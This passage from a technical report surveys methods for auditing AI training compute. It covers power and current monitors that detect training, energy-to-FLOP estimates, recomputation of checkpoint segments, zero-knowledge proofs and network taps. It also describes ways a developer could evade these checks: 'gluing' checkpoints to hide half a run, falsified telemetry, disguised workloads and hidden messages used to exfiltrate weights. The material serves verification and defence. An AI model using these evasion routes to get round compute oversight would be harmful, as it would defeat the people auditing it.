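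Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out, and could count FLOP without double-counting. This comes closest to the signed meter an auditor would want. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if someone breaks into it, the whole guarantee fails. Nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip down.

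None of these designs was available as a working product when Ansari published the review in April 2026. Ansari places on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. By that estimate, if a chipmaker started at the end of 2026, signed readings would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

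Existing security features don't solve this problem. The H100 has a confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator. Monfared and colleagues write that it seals some telemetry but doesn't guarantee an account of how much the chip was used. They also point out that other researchers have broken such protections with cheap equipment, and that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from what the mode is meant to withstand. Physical attacks are a greater concern in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing because the company with a motive to cheat has the chips in its own building.

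The main argument for signed readings is that an auditor could use them with a list of chips to calculate total compute without relying on the developer's logs. The developer wouldn't have to reveal its model's design or its data. Ansari also argues that the chips needn't be impossible to break into. It may be enough that tampering leaves traces, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. That seems a sensible standard for audits, although someone then has to inspect the enclosures, and the auditor has to trust the chipmaker that installed the keys.

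Even a perfect meter would count everything the chip did, so the developer would still have to show how much of the total the counting rule excludes. Meter readings could prove that a run stayed below a threshold if the total for all the developer's chips was below it, but a large company's total will usually be many times higher.

For the near future, Ansari suggests using adapted versions of the existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and sealed processors where the stakes are higher. But an auditor can't assume that a developer will cooperate. Unsigned readings work well for catching honest mistakes, such as Megatron-LM's threefold overcount, but a developer willing to falsify its token logs can also falsify its telemetry. To detect that, the auditor needs readings from equipment the developer doesn't control.

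## Power, current and network readings taken from outside

A busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one, so an auditor can learn something about what a cluster is doing from a meter on its power supply. If the auditor owns the meter and seals it, the developer can't edit its readings the way it could edit a log. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power, and rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection of large-scale computing.

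An outside meter could help an auditor detect training and estimate how many FLOP it used. Detection only requires a feature of the signal that training has and other permitted work lacks. Estimating FLOP also requires knowing how much energy an operation takes, so a method that detects training almost perfectly can still be useless for counting FLOP. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power. Later experiments have measured how well detection and counting work, mostly at a very small scale.

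### Detecting training from a chip's supply current

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested detection on one H200, a successor to the H100. A Rogowski coil on the chip's auxiliary power supply took about 200,000 samples per second. This type of coil senses changes in a cable's current without touching the conductor. The recordings cover 23.4 hours and 62 runs, in which the chip trained a small language model, served it to users, did calculations unrelated to AI, or idled.

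Kimpson fitted a detector only to the work the operator had declared, which was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The detector cuts the signal into 5-second windows, calculates 25 features of each, and flags any window that looks unlike the declared work. Detectors often learn from labelled examples of training, but this one needs no examples of forbidden work. However, the operator has to declare everything the chip will do.

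The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle ones. For continuous monitoring, Kimpson required three of five consecutive windows to be flagged before the monitor raised an alarm. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

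The chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours, so the false-alarm result is less impressive than it looks. There were no false alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation, but the test was so short that the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. A company that serves customers around the clock would need a much longer trial.

An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. It flagged every window of a run that performed training steps but discarded each update, so no model improved. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

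The detector depends heavily on its reference, the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of text generation on a single day, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. When the reference contained only text generation, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. These false alarms are obvious, but a flawed reference can also cause the detector to miss training. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers supervise the recording and then test the detector with work they know to be training.

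Detectors fitted on other machines can be even less predictable. Kimpson tried two published classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted to their own H200 recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but missed one training run completely. An auditor could not have predicted from the classifiers alone which result each would give.

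None of these readings could give a FLOP count. The coil senses changes in current but not steady current or voltage, so an auditor can't calculate power from it. It also misses whatever the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board. Kimpson also chose features that don't depend on the signal's strength, so they wouldn't change if the current doubled but its pattern stayed the same.

### Detecting training from a site's power meter

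Putting a coil on every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would take a lot of equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a single meter on the whole facility would be enough. When many chips train one model, they all calculate at the same time, exchange results, then start the next step. Power rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second in their power model. Inference has no shared rhythm in their power model because requests arrive and finish at different times.

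Training steps speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links get congested, so their rhythm spreads across nearby frequencies instead of showing up as a narrow spike at one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore use a method that engineers developed to follow drifting tones in passive sonar. The program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and scores each frequency in each frame by how far it stands out. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest total score, subtracting a penalty whenever the path jumps to another frequency. If the best path scores above a threshold, the program reports training.

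In tests on simulated power readings, the method detected at least 96% of the traces that contained a large training run, even when the rhythm of the power draw varied a lot. The detection threshold was set so that 1% of traces without such a run caused a false alarm. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 59% when it varied slightly.

The meter has to be fast enough to see individual steps:

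| Meter | Share of training traces detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings per second, no averaging | Nearly all |
| 1 reading per second, no averaging | 33% |
| 20 readings per second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings per second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

If the meter filters out fast changes before it takes each reading, it needs about 3.4 readings per second instead of 2. An instrument can easily take readings this often, but a billing meter that records energy every 15 minutes would not show the rhythm.

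A day contains 288 five-minute traces, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a stricter test that combined the evidence from all the traces in a day, and got 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The simulation is the main weakness of the study. Its model of training power comes from published measurements, but the researchers devised the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. They also found that the power-management circuits of a real A100 oscillated at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. Inference on large batches of stored requests could have a regular cycle too. An auditor would need to learn what each site's readings look like when no training is running before trusting an alarm there.

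The frequency range may also need adjusting. The program searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on batches of 16.8 million tokens, and at its reported speed each batch took about six seconds, or 0.16 cycles per second. The program could still detect any shorter cycles within each step, but the main cycle would be below its search range. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier can extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

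An auditor can use the rhythm to estimate how often a step happens, but not how much arithmetic each step contains. Two runs with one step per second could train models of very different sizes. The rhythm might still help an auditor check a developer's records, although the study doesn't suggest this. If the meter shows a step every six seconds for 78 days, the training log should contain about 1.1 million steps. The auditor would still need the number of tokens per step and the model's size to calculate FLOP.

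### Converting energy into FLOP

The basic idea for counting is to add up power over time to get energy, subtract the energy that went into anything besides arithmetic, and divide the rest by the energy per operation. An experiment in 2026 tried this on two Nvidia V100s, joined by Nvidia's NVLink connection, using three signals: power, memory activity and the traffic between the chips. Its equation amounts to

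FLOP = (E − a × M − b × L − P × t) ÷ e

where

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| E | Energy used during the job, after subtracting the chips' idle power | Power readings, twice a second |
| M | Data moved between the chips and their memory | Memory-activity readings and the V100's maximum memory speed |
| a | Energy to move a given amount of data to or from memory | Calibration |
| L | Data moved over NVLink | Traffic counters |
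| b | Energy to move a given amount of data over NVLink | Calibration |
| P | Extra power needed to run any job, whatever its size | Calibration |
| t | Duration of the job | Clock |
| e | Energy per operation | Calibration |

The part in brackets is the energy left over for arithmetic. No sensor measures a, b, P or e, so the researcher calibrated the equation by running jobs with a known number of operations, counted with PyTorch's FlopCounterMode, and choosing the four values that best fitted those jobs.

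Two V100s are far too small to train a modern large model, so the experiment used a script that trained small language models on random tokens. The models had between 3 and 32 layers and processed sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens. Of 91 configurations, the researcher used the 88 that kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time, and ran each ten times. The researcher calibrated the equation on a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 different random splits.

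| Method | Signals | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Power, memory activity, NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Equation | Power, memory activity | 15.1% |
| Equation | Power | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, on its own or as a correction to the power-only equation | All three, plus duration | 10.4% |

The network traffic added nothing, probably because of how the two chips shared the work. Each held a complete copy of the model, and after every step they exchanged their gradients. The amount they exchanged depended on the number of parameters, but not on how much text they had just processed. A step with a batch of 32 texts therefore sent about as much data over NVLink as a step with a batch of 2, while doing 16 times the arithmetic. In a large cluster, developers split a model across many chips, so traffic might reveal more there. (Auditors could also record traffic for a different purpose,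 to recompute samples of the work.)

The researcher concluded that power readings alone may be enough, which would spare auditors from installing network taps. Power alone is enough for the equation, but the most accurate method again used power, current and network readings together. That method also replaced the equation with a more flexible formula, so it's unclear which change reduced the error.

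A median error of 10.4% is well within the European Commission's 30% margin, but with the three-signal equation many configurations were off by more than 20%. An auditor deciding whether a particular run crossed a threshold needs to know how large the error could be for that run. A longer run wouldn't necessarily reduce the error. Random noise in power readings averages out over months, but if the equation is 15% off for a particular model and batch size, it will stay 15% off for as long as the developer trains with those settings.

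The power readings came from sensors on the V100s' circuit boards, through Nvidia's software, and the other two signals came from Nvidia's chip counters. The experiment therefore tested whether energy can be converted to FLOP, but not whether an auditor could do it with an external meter, which would also measure the power used by fans, ordinary processors and power supplies.

The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from Nvidia that draws at most 25 watts. Its power reading covers the CPU and GPU together. Of 26 configurations, 21 kept the GPU busy enough for the test. In each of 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated the equation on 14 of these and tested it on the other 7. The mean error was 4.5%, and the estimates were too high about as often as they were too low. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one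 configuration was off by more than 10%.

The two experiments can't show why the V100 errors were larger. The researcher changed the chip, the number format, the number of chips and the range of configurations all at once, and reported a mean for one experiment and a median for the other. The cause would be useful to know because auditors care about much larger systems still.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) predicts a chip's power from its MFU, whereas an auditor would have to estimate MFU from power. It checks its predictions against hardware measurements for language-model training in which arithmetic is the bottleneck. According to the paper, an earlier method of relating FLOP to energy relied mostly on theoretical efficiency figures, so its accuracy on practical workloads remained uncertain. An auditor's estimate could be too high because a chip that is waiting for data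 from memory can draw a lot of power while doing little arithmetic.

### Why the energy per operation varies

The hardest value to pin down is e, the energy per operation. A chip does arithmetic by switching transistors, which takes energy to charge tiny capacitances in the circuit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the energy per operation as

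e = α × C × V² ÷ n

where C is the total capacitance of the circuit, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage, and n is the number of operations per cycle. Clock speed isn't in the formula, so running twice as fast doesn't in itself change the energy per operation. However, chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, and that does raise it.

They measured how energy per operation varies on an A100 by running matrix multiplications with known operation counts. They tried 60 combinations of number format, matrix values and data location. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, with 32-bit floating-point numbers using the most and 8-bit integers the least. The values changed it by a factor of 1.88, since some numbers cause more transistors to switch than others. The location of the data changed it by only 4%, though it would probably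 matter more for work that uses memory heavily. They couldn't control the clock speed, and assumed from the physics of such chips that voltage could add a further factor of about 1.5.

Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Suppose a cluster of A100s used 5 gigawatt-hours on 16-bit matrix multiplication. This is 1.8 × 10^13 joules, which gives

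1.8 × 10^13 ÷ (2.19 × 10^-12) = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

at the expensive end of the range, and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the cheap end. The meter could be perfect and the auditor still wouldn't know which side of the EU threshold the total was on. If the auditor didn't know the number format either, the range would run from 9.2 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^25.

The V100 estimates had median errors of only 10% to 15%, probably because all 88 configurations used the same 16-bit format, the same two chips and the same kind of random text. The A100 measurements, by contrast, included extreme cases, such as matrices containing only zeros. Ordinary training jobs are probably similar enough for a calibrated estimate to work fairly well, as long as the job in question resembles the ones used for calibration.

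Subtracting idle power isn't straightforward either, because the A100's idle draw ranged from 63 to 96 watts depending on whether it was cold or had just finished a heavy job.

Kimpson and colleagues use these measurements to calculate how much undeclared computation a power reading could fail to rule out. They express it as a share of the chip's peak output in the declared format over the same period. If the auditor knows only the power and the number format of the declared work, the upper bound is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because a chip can do more operations per second in a smaller number format. They reached 0.41 in a practical test, so the true limit is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too high for a power reading alone to show that a declared figure is complete.

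If the auditor could rerun the declared work on separate hardware and measure its energy, the bound would fall to about 0.34. Further assumptions about the type of undeclared work and the chip's idle power would lower it to 0.059. But the energy from the second run is comparable only if the auditor knows the clock speed of the original chips, which nobody can yet observe reliably from outside. Without it, the bound stays at about 1, so 0.059 is more a target for future instruments than a bound an auditor could achieve now.

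The analysis also assumes that the declared work ran, because a power meter can't confirm this. The analysis counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated forward passes. These energy readings, like those in the V100 experiment, came from the chip's own counter. A meter on the supply cable would add its own errors.

### From a few chips to a frontier cluster

According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs now draw more than 100 megawatts. The two V100s drew at most about 600 watts, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Kimpson's study of electrical current used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the site-meter study did not use a real site.

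Large clusters could be easier to measure in some respects. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2% to 3%, and random differences of that size would mostly cancel out across thousands of chips. The rhythm of training should also be clearer in a large cluster. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, it changed the power by only about 0.4%. But an error that affects every chip in the same way, such as a wrong assumption about the number format, would not cancel out even across 100,000 chips. No one has yet extended the bound on undeclared work to many chips. Kimpson and colleagues call this an open question because the operator can choose how to spread the work among the chips.

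An auditor would have to recalibrate the constants for each generation of chips. The V100 has no 8-bit floating-point format, so the experiment on it couldn't cover a run like DeepSeek-V3's. For a run that mixes formats, an auditor would need to know the energy per operation in each format and the share of operations done in each.

A site's meter also measures a lot of power that never reaches the chips. To estimate a cluster's power, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the other hardware in the servers, then by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, the chips would account for only 46% of the total. Cooling varies with the weather as well as the load, so an auditor who assumed that the chips' share was constant would overestimate computation in hot weather. Detection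 is less sensitive to this because it relies on changes that happen about once a second, which a steady cooling load doesn't affect. For counting computation, it would be better to meter the server racks, after the power for cooling has branched off.

Most large sites also do several kinds of work at once. In the main simulation of the site-meter study, one training run used 90% of the power for AI work, but the program still detected training when that share was only 20%. Estimating a run's compute is much harder when other work shares the site, because a meter shows only total power. To separate the energy used for training from the energy used for serving customers, the auditor needs the scheduler log, which shows which machines did what.

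Deliberate disguise can raise the error of an estimate or make training harder to detect.

An auditor could avoid many of these problems by calibrating on the cluster itself. An hour-long test run of the declared model, like the one that could supply a utilisation rate, would also calibrate the meter if the auditor read it at the same time. Suppose the cluster performed 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in that hour and used 20 megawatt-hours. If the meter showed 32,000 megawatt-hours for the whole training run, the estimate would be

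2.4 × 10^22 × 32,000 ÷ 20 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This calibration would account for the chips, number format, cooling and program efficiency together, so the auditor wouldn't have to estimate each separately. It also wouldn't rely on the developer's token count for the full run. But somebody would have to install the meter before training began, and the result would be correct only if the energy per operation stayed the same for months and nothing else drew power through the meter. Longer training texts, a different number format or a hot month would each change the energy per operation. The auditor could repeat the test hour several times during the run to measure how much it changed.

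The result would still be an estimate, because it depends on a ratio observed in a few test hours. An estimate may be enough when a developer is far from a threshold. At the lowest energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues found in their 60 combinations, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 operations on A100s would take about 2,200 megawatt-hours. A site with only A100s that used 500 megawatt-hours in total almost certainly wasn't used to train a model above that threshold, whatever its logs contain.

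## Recomputing samples of the declared work

An auditor can use re-execution to test whether the training run in a developer's records took place, which a power meter can't show. The auditor runs parts of the declared work again and checks that the results match the recorded ones. If they match, the auditor has evidence for the model's size and the number of training tokens, the two inputs to the architecture-based estimate that otherwise come from the developer alone.

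### From commitment to comparison

This approach to checking large training runs comes from two 2023 papers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, outlined a system for governments but left its central verification problem unsolved. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then developed practical tests and tried them on small language models. Both papers build on "proof of learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to prove who trained a model.

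The developer starts by committing to its records. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. The developer can send the auditor the codes during training and keep the files to itself. If it later changes even one character of a file, the file will no longer match its code.

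The committed files include the training program and its settings, the text in the order the model trained on it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. After the developer has committed to all the checkpoints, the auditor picks some segments at random. For each one, a machine that both sides trust loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the declared text, and produces its own version of the next checkpoint.

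The auditor then compares the two versions. Choi and colleagues treat the parameters as coordinates in space and calculate

error = distance between the repeated and recorded checkpoints ÷ average distance that the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint

If both runs moved 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance large enough to allow for the differences between honest repeats.

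### Hiding half of a training run

Choi and colleagues tested their methods mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Then they simulated a dishonest developer, for example by adding undeclared text to a single segment, either an extra 50% of the same kind of text or an extra 5% of computer code. Either way, the repeated segment ended much further from the recorded checkpoint than it did in honest repeats.

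A developer that wants to understate its training compute has to hide some of its work. Suppose it used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 8 × 10^24. If it trained on twice the declared text in every segment, checking any one segment would probably expose it. It would be harder to catch if it deleted half of the run from the records and presented the checkpoints on either side of the gap as consecutive, because only one segment would then be false. If 1,100 segments remained, an auditor who checked 59 at random would have about a 5% chance of picking the false one.

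Choi and colleagues call joining two runs in this way a "gluing" attack, and their defence is to run less compute-intensive tests on every segment. In their GPT-2 example, the parameters jumped further at the join than they moved in the surrounding segments. They also found that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than other text, an advantage that fades gradually. After the join, the model showed no such advantage on text from the segments that supposedly came before. Running these tests on 1% of the text in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training itself, not counting the compute needed to repeat suspicious segments.

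The developer could also delete the beginning of the run and claim that a half-trained model was the random starting point. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose calculating the starting parameters and the order of the text from the hashes of the dataset. Changing any item in the dataset would then change both, so the developer couldn't choose a convenient starting point.

Two gaps in these defences remain. The tests can miss a modest amount of extra text in a few segments. This matters if the auditor is looking for copyrighted works or a hidden backdoor, but much less for measuring training compute, because the extra text hardly changes the total. It would be more serious if a developer could disguise a large jump by secretly using a lower learning rate than it declared, so that each step moved the parameters less. Choi and colleagues don't know whether this is possible without making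 the model worse.

### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% are false, each random pick has a 95% chance of being an honest segment. The chance that 59 picks are all honest is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the auditor finds at least one false segment with a probability of about 95%. A smaller false share requires many more checks:

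| False segments | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance with 59 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

The calculation assumes that the developer committed to the records before it could know which segments the auditor would pick, and that a check always exposes a false segment. If a check exposes only half of them, 59 checks have a 78% chance of exposing a false segment when 5% are false, and the auditor needs 119 checks to get back to 95%. A clean result means that the auditor would probably have noticed if 5% or more of the segments had been false. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the developer reported the run honestly.

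The number of checks hardly depends on the number of segments, so an auditor can save a lot of work by making the segments shorter, but the developer then has to store more checkpoints. The table shows this tradeoff for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with about 1.1 million steps. One 16-bit copy of the model's parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes.

| Steps per segment | Number of segments | Compute for 59 checks, as a share of the run | Storage for the parameters |
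|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.4% | 0.9 petabytes |
| 100 | 11,000 | 0.54% | 8.9 petabytes |
| 1 | 1.1 million | 0.005% | 890 petabytes |

Restarting training also requires the optimiser's running averages, which can need several times as much space as the parameters. Segments of about 100 steps seem a reasonable compromise. The 59 checks would then take about 165,000 H100-hours, or 12 days on a cluster of 576 chips if it ran as efficiently as Meta's.

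Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the auditor's work. The developer would repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often, so that the auditor could pick a much shorter piece to recompute. With 1,000-step segments, the developer would still have to repeat 5.4% of the run, but the auditor would need far less hardware.

### Why honest repeats can differ

Rerunning a training segment can produce slightly different parameters even if the developer reported it honestly, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order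 that can depend on the software, the type of chip and the size of the matrices. During training, each small difference affects the next step, so the two runs gradually diverge.

The evidence on reproducibility is better for inference than for training. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models repeatedly on several types of Nvidia chip, using standard software. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type, as long as the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of each layer across chips stayed the same. The only exception was a routine for certain compressed models, in which parallel processes added to the same total in whatever order they finished.

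An auditor may not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, and used it to predict every bit of a forward pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The program is a working prototype, but Cankaya hasn't optimised it for speed. It could be useful in audits of training compute because the European Commission's rule also counts some inference. The developer would have to log only one extra number for each forward pass, the batch size.

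Training also has a backward pass, and large runs combine results from many chips. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), report that making the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model exactly repeatable on eight H100s slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2%. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention. The slowdown could be much greater for large models whose layers are divided among several chips, because the repeatable settings reduce the speed of the connections between those chips by 64% to 89% when they combine large results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose software to avoid this loss but haven't built it yet.

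Researchers disagree about whether a recomputed result must match the original exactly. Choi and colleagues accept approximate matches, whereas Cankaya worries that a developer could exploit any tolerance to send hidden messages or conceal extra computation. For an audit of one declared run, an approximate match is probably enough, since leaving out a large part of the training should change the parameters by much more than rounding does. The auditor would still have to set the tolerance by repeating the same segment of that model's training several times, because a tolerance measured on GPT-2 may not suit a model thousands of times larger.

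Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because the developer can't commit in advance to text the model hasn't generated yet. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training. The developer could still commit to each batch of answers after generating it, and an auditor could repeat both the generation and the training step, but this wouldn't protect as well against a false starting point or a convenient choice of data.

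### Keeping weights and data secret

To repeat a segment, the auditor's machine needs the model's parameters, training program and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer brings its files there, and the cluster checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and releases only the verdict. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor keeps the material secure, and leave confidentiality to later research.

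For a national regulator, a guarded room at the developer's site and an auditor bound by confidentiality might be enough. Finding suitable machines would be harder, because the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training, and some developers use chips that outsiders can't easily buy. Two rival states would have an additional problem, since neither would trust a chip the other could have tampered with.

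### MIRI's design with network taps

In the June 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, proposes a system to get around this distrust. It is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, and would work with existing AI chips.

The evidence comes from taps on the network cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. Each tap copies the traffic and hashes it. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to an isolated computing room inside its own data centre.

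At least three separate computers in that room repeat the work. The developer, the auditor, and a third party each trust a different one. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, it may contain no more than the hashes the auditor chose. Each side can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation without trusting them fully, because a simpler device gives the chips the inputs but not the result the developer claimed, so a tampered chip can't just return the expected answer.

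If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. Cankaya treats a mismatch in the recomputed result more cautiously, because either a technical fault or a false claim could cause it. The two sides would need to test the system for common faults and agree in advance how to investigate any mismatches those faults don't explain.

The design is less developed for training than for inference. Cankaya's step-by-step example follows a customer's request through the system. To monitor training, the taps would have to surround an entire cluster or record the much heavier traffic between its servers.

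Some of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trading, researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and Cankaya's program for reproducing chip rounding works. The complete system and a tap that two rivals could both rely on are still plans. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe such a tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

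### Limiting what can leave a cluster

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, also proposes placing a device between the chips and the outside world. The device records commitments to the encrypted traffic, and the auditor periodically picks an output at random. The developer must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well. The developer could do this in an enclosure that the auditor controls, let the auditor recompute the output in an enclosure that the developer controls, or provide a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the secrets behind it.

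The aim is to limit how much information from undeclared work could be hidden in the output. If a permitted computation gives a token probability p, that token carries −log2(p) bits of information that the computation didn't predict. At a probability of 99%, this is about 0.015 bits. A token picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would carry about 17 bits.

Suppose a cluster sends out a billion tokens a day, with an average of 0.01 unexplained bits per token. At most 10 million bits a day could then carry hidden information. At that rate, smuggling out the 16-bit parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 1,800 years. If nobody checked the tokens and each could carry 17 bits, it would take about a year.

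This could make secret training much less useful, but it doesn't count FLOP. A developer could train an undeclared model inside the cluster without sending anything out. The design would therefore be more useful for enforcing a treaty than for checking a declared figure. It is also still a plan. The paper describes the architecture, the protocol and possible attacks, and sketches how to build a prototype.

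### A zero-knowledge proof of training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use zero-knowledge proofs for training itself, so the auditor never needs to see the developer's data or parameters. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, dataset and starting parameters. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step, while taps or special network cards record the traffic between servers.

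The auditor then picks a step and some random entries in its matrices. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and produces a proof that those entries follow from the committed inputs. If 1% of the entries in the matrices are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss the error only about once in 10^20 attempts. That probability applies only to the step being checked, so the auditor still has to sample enough steps to find false ones elsewhere in the run.

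At each step, the proposal's proof adds that step's FLOP to a running total of training compute and checks that the total is below a limit the developer declared in advance. The FLOP for each step is calculated from the committed design, not read from a counter on the chip. This would be an architecture-based calculation whose inputs the auditor can check without seeing them.

Nobody has shown that the complete method works. Earlier systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite can prove a single forward pass or one fine-tuning step for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they use simplified arithmetic instead of the chips' floating-point arithmetic. One of them, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens, according to Cankaya's working paper.

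Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They estimate it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a large training run, mainly to make the training exactly repeatable. However, they list 13 open problems and say nobody has demonstrated a proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the larger training and fine-tuning systems they cite, unless they mean a proof in the chips' own arithmetic. They also say a fundamental obstacle at this point would require a new protocol, so the 36 months are best read as a target.

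The first version would cover only the pre-training of models that use all their parameters for every token. It wouldn't apply to a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, to reinforcement learning, or to training spread across several data centres.

### From repeated segments to a FLOP count

Once the auditor has confirmed that the declared work took place, counting its operations is fairly easy. The auditor can profile the sampled segments while repeating them, then multiply the average count per step by the number of steps, as long as the sample includes every stage of training. The total is still an estimate for the segments not repeated, but its inputs no longer depend only on the developer's claims.

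Shavit accepts that hashed records of some runs don't prove that a developer hasn't trained other models. Adding power readings doesn't settle this, because the developer can still choose the number format and data for any hidden work, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. To rule out other runs, the auditor would have to account for all of the developer's chip time.

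## Accounting for all of a company's computing

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime. An auditor asked to confirm the delay would have no declared compute figure to start from, because the model doesn't exist yet. The auditor would have to find out what all of the company's machines were doing to show that none had begun the pre-training.

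Compute accounting does this with a balance:

unexplained remainder = chip-hours available − declared work − idle time

The chip-hours available are the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Auditors can compare this total with the chip-hours the company accounts for. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison for uranium and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Inspectors can reweigh uranium later, but auditors can check past chip use only through records.

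### An invented month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month, which gives it 10,000 × 720, or 7.2 million, GPU-hours to account for.

| Use | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared pre-training run | 3,000,000 | 41.7% |
| Experiments | 1,300,000 | 18.1% |
| Serving customers | 1,540,000 | 21.4% |
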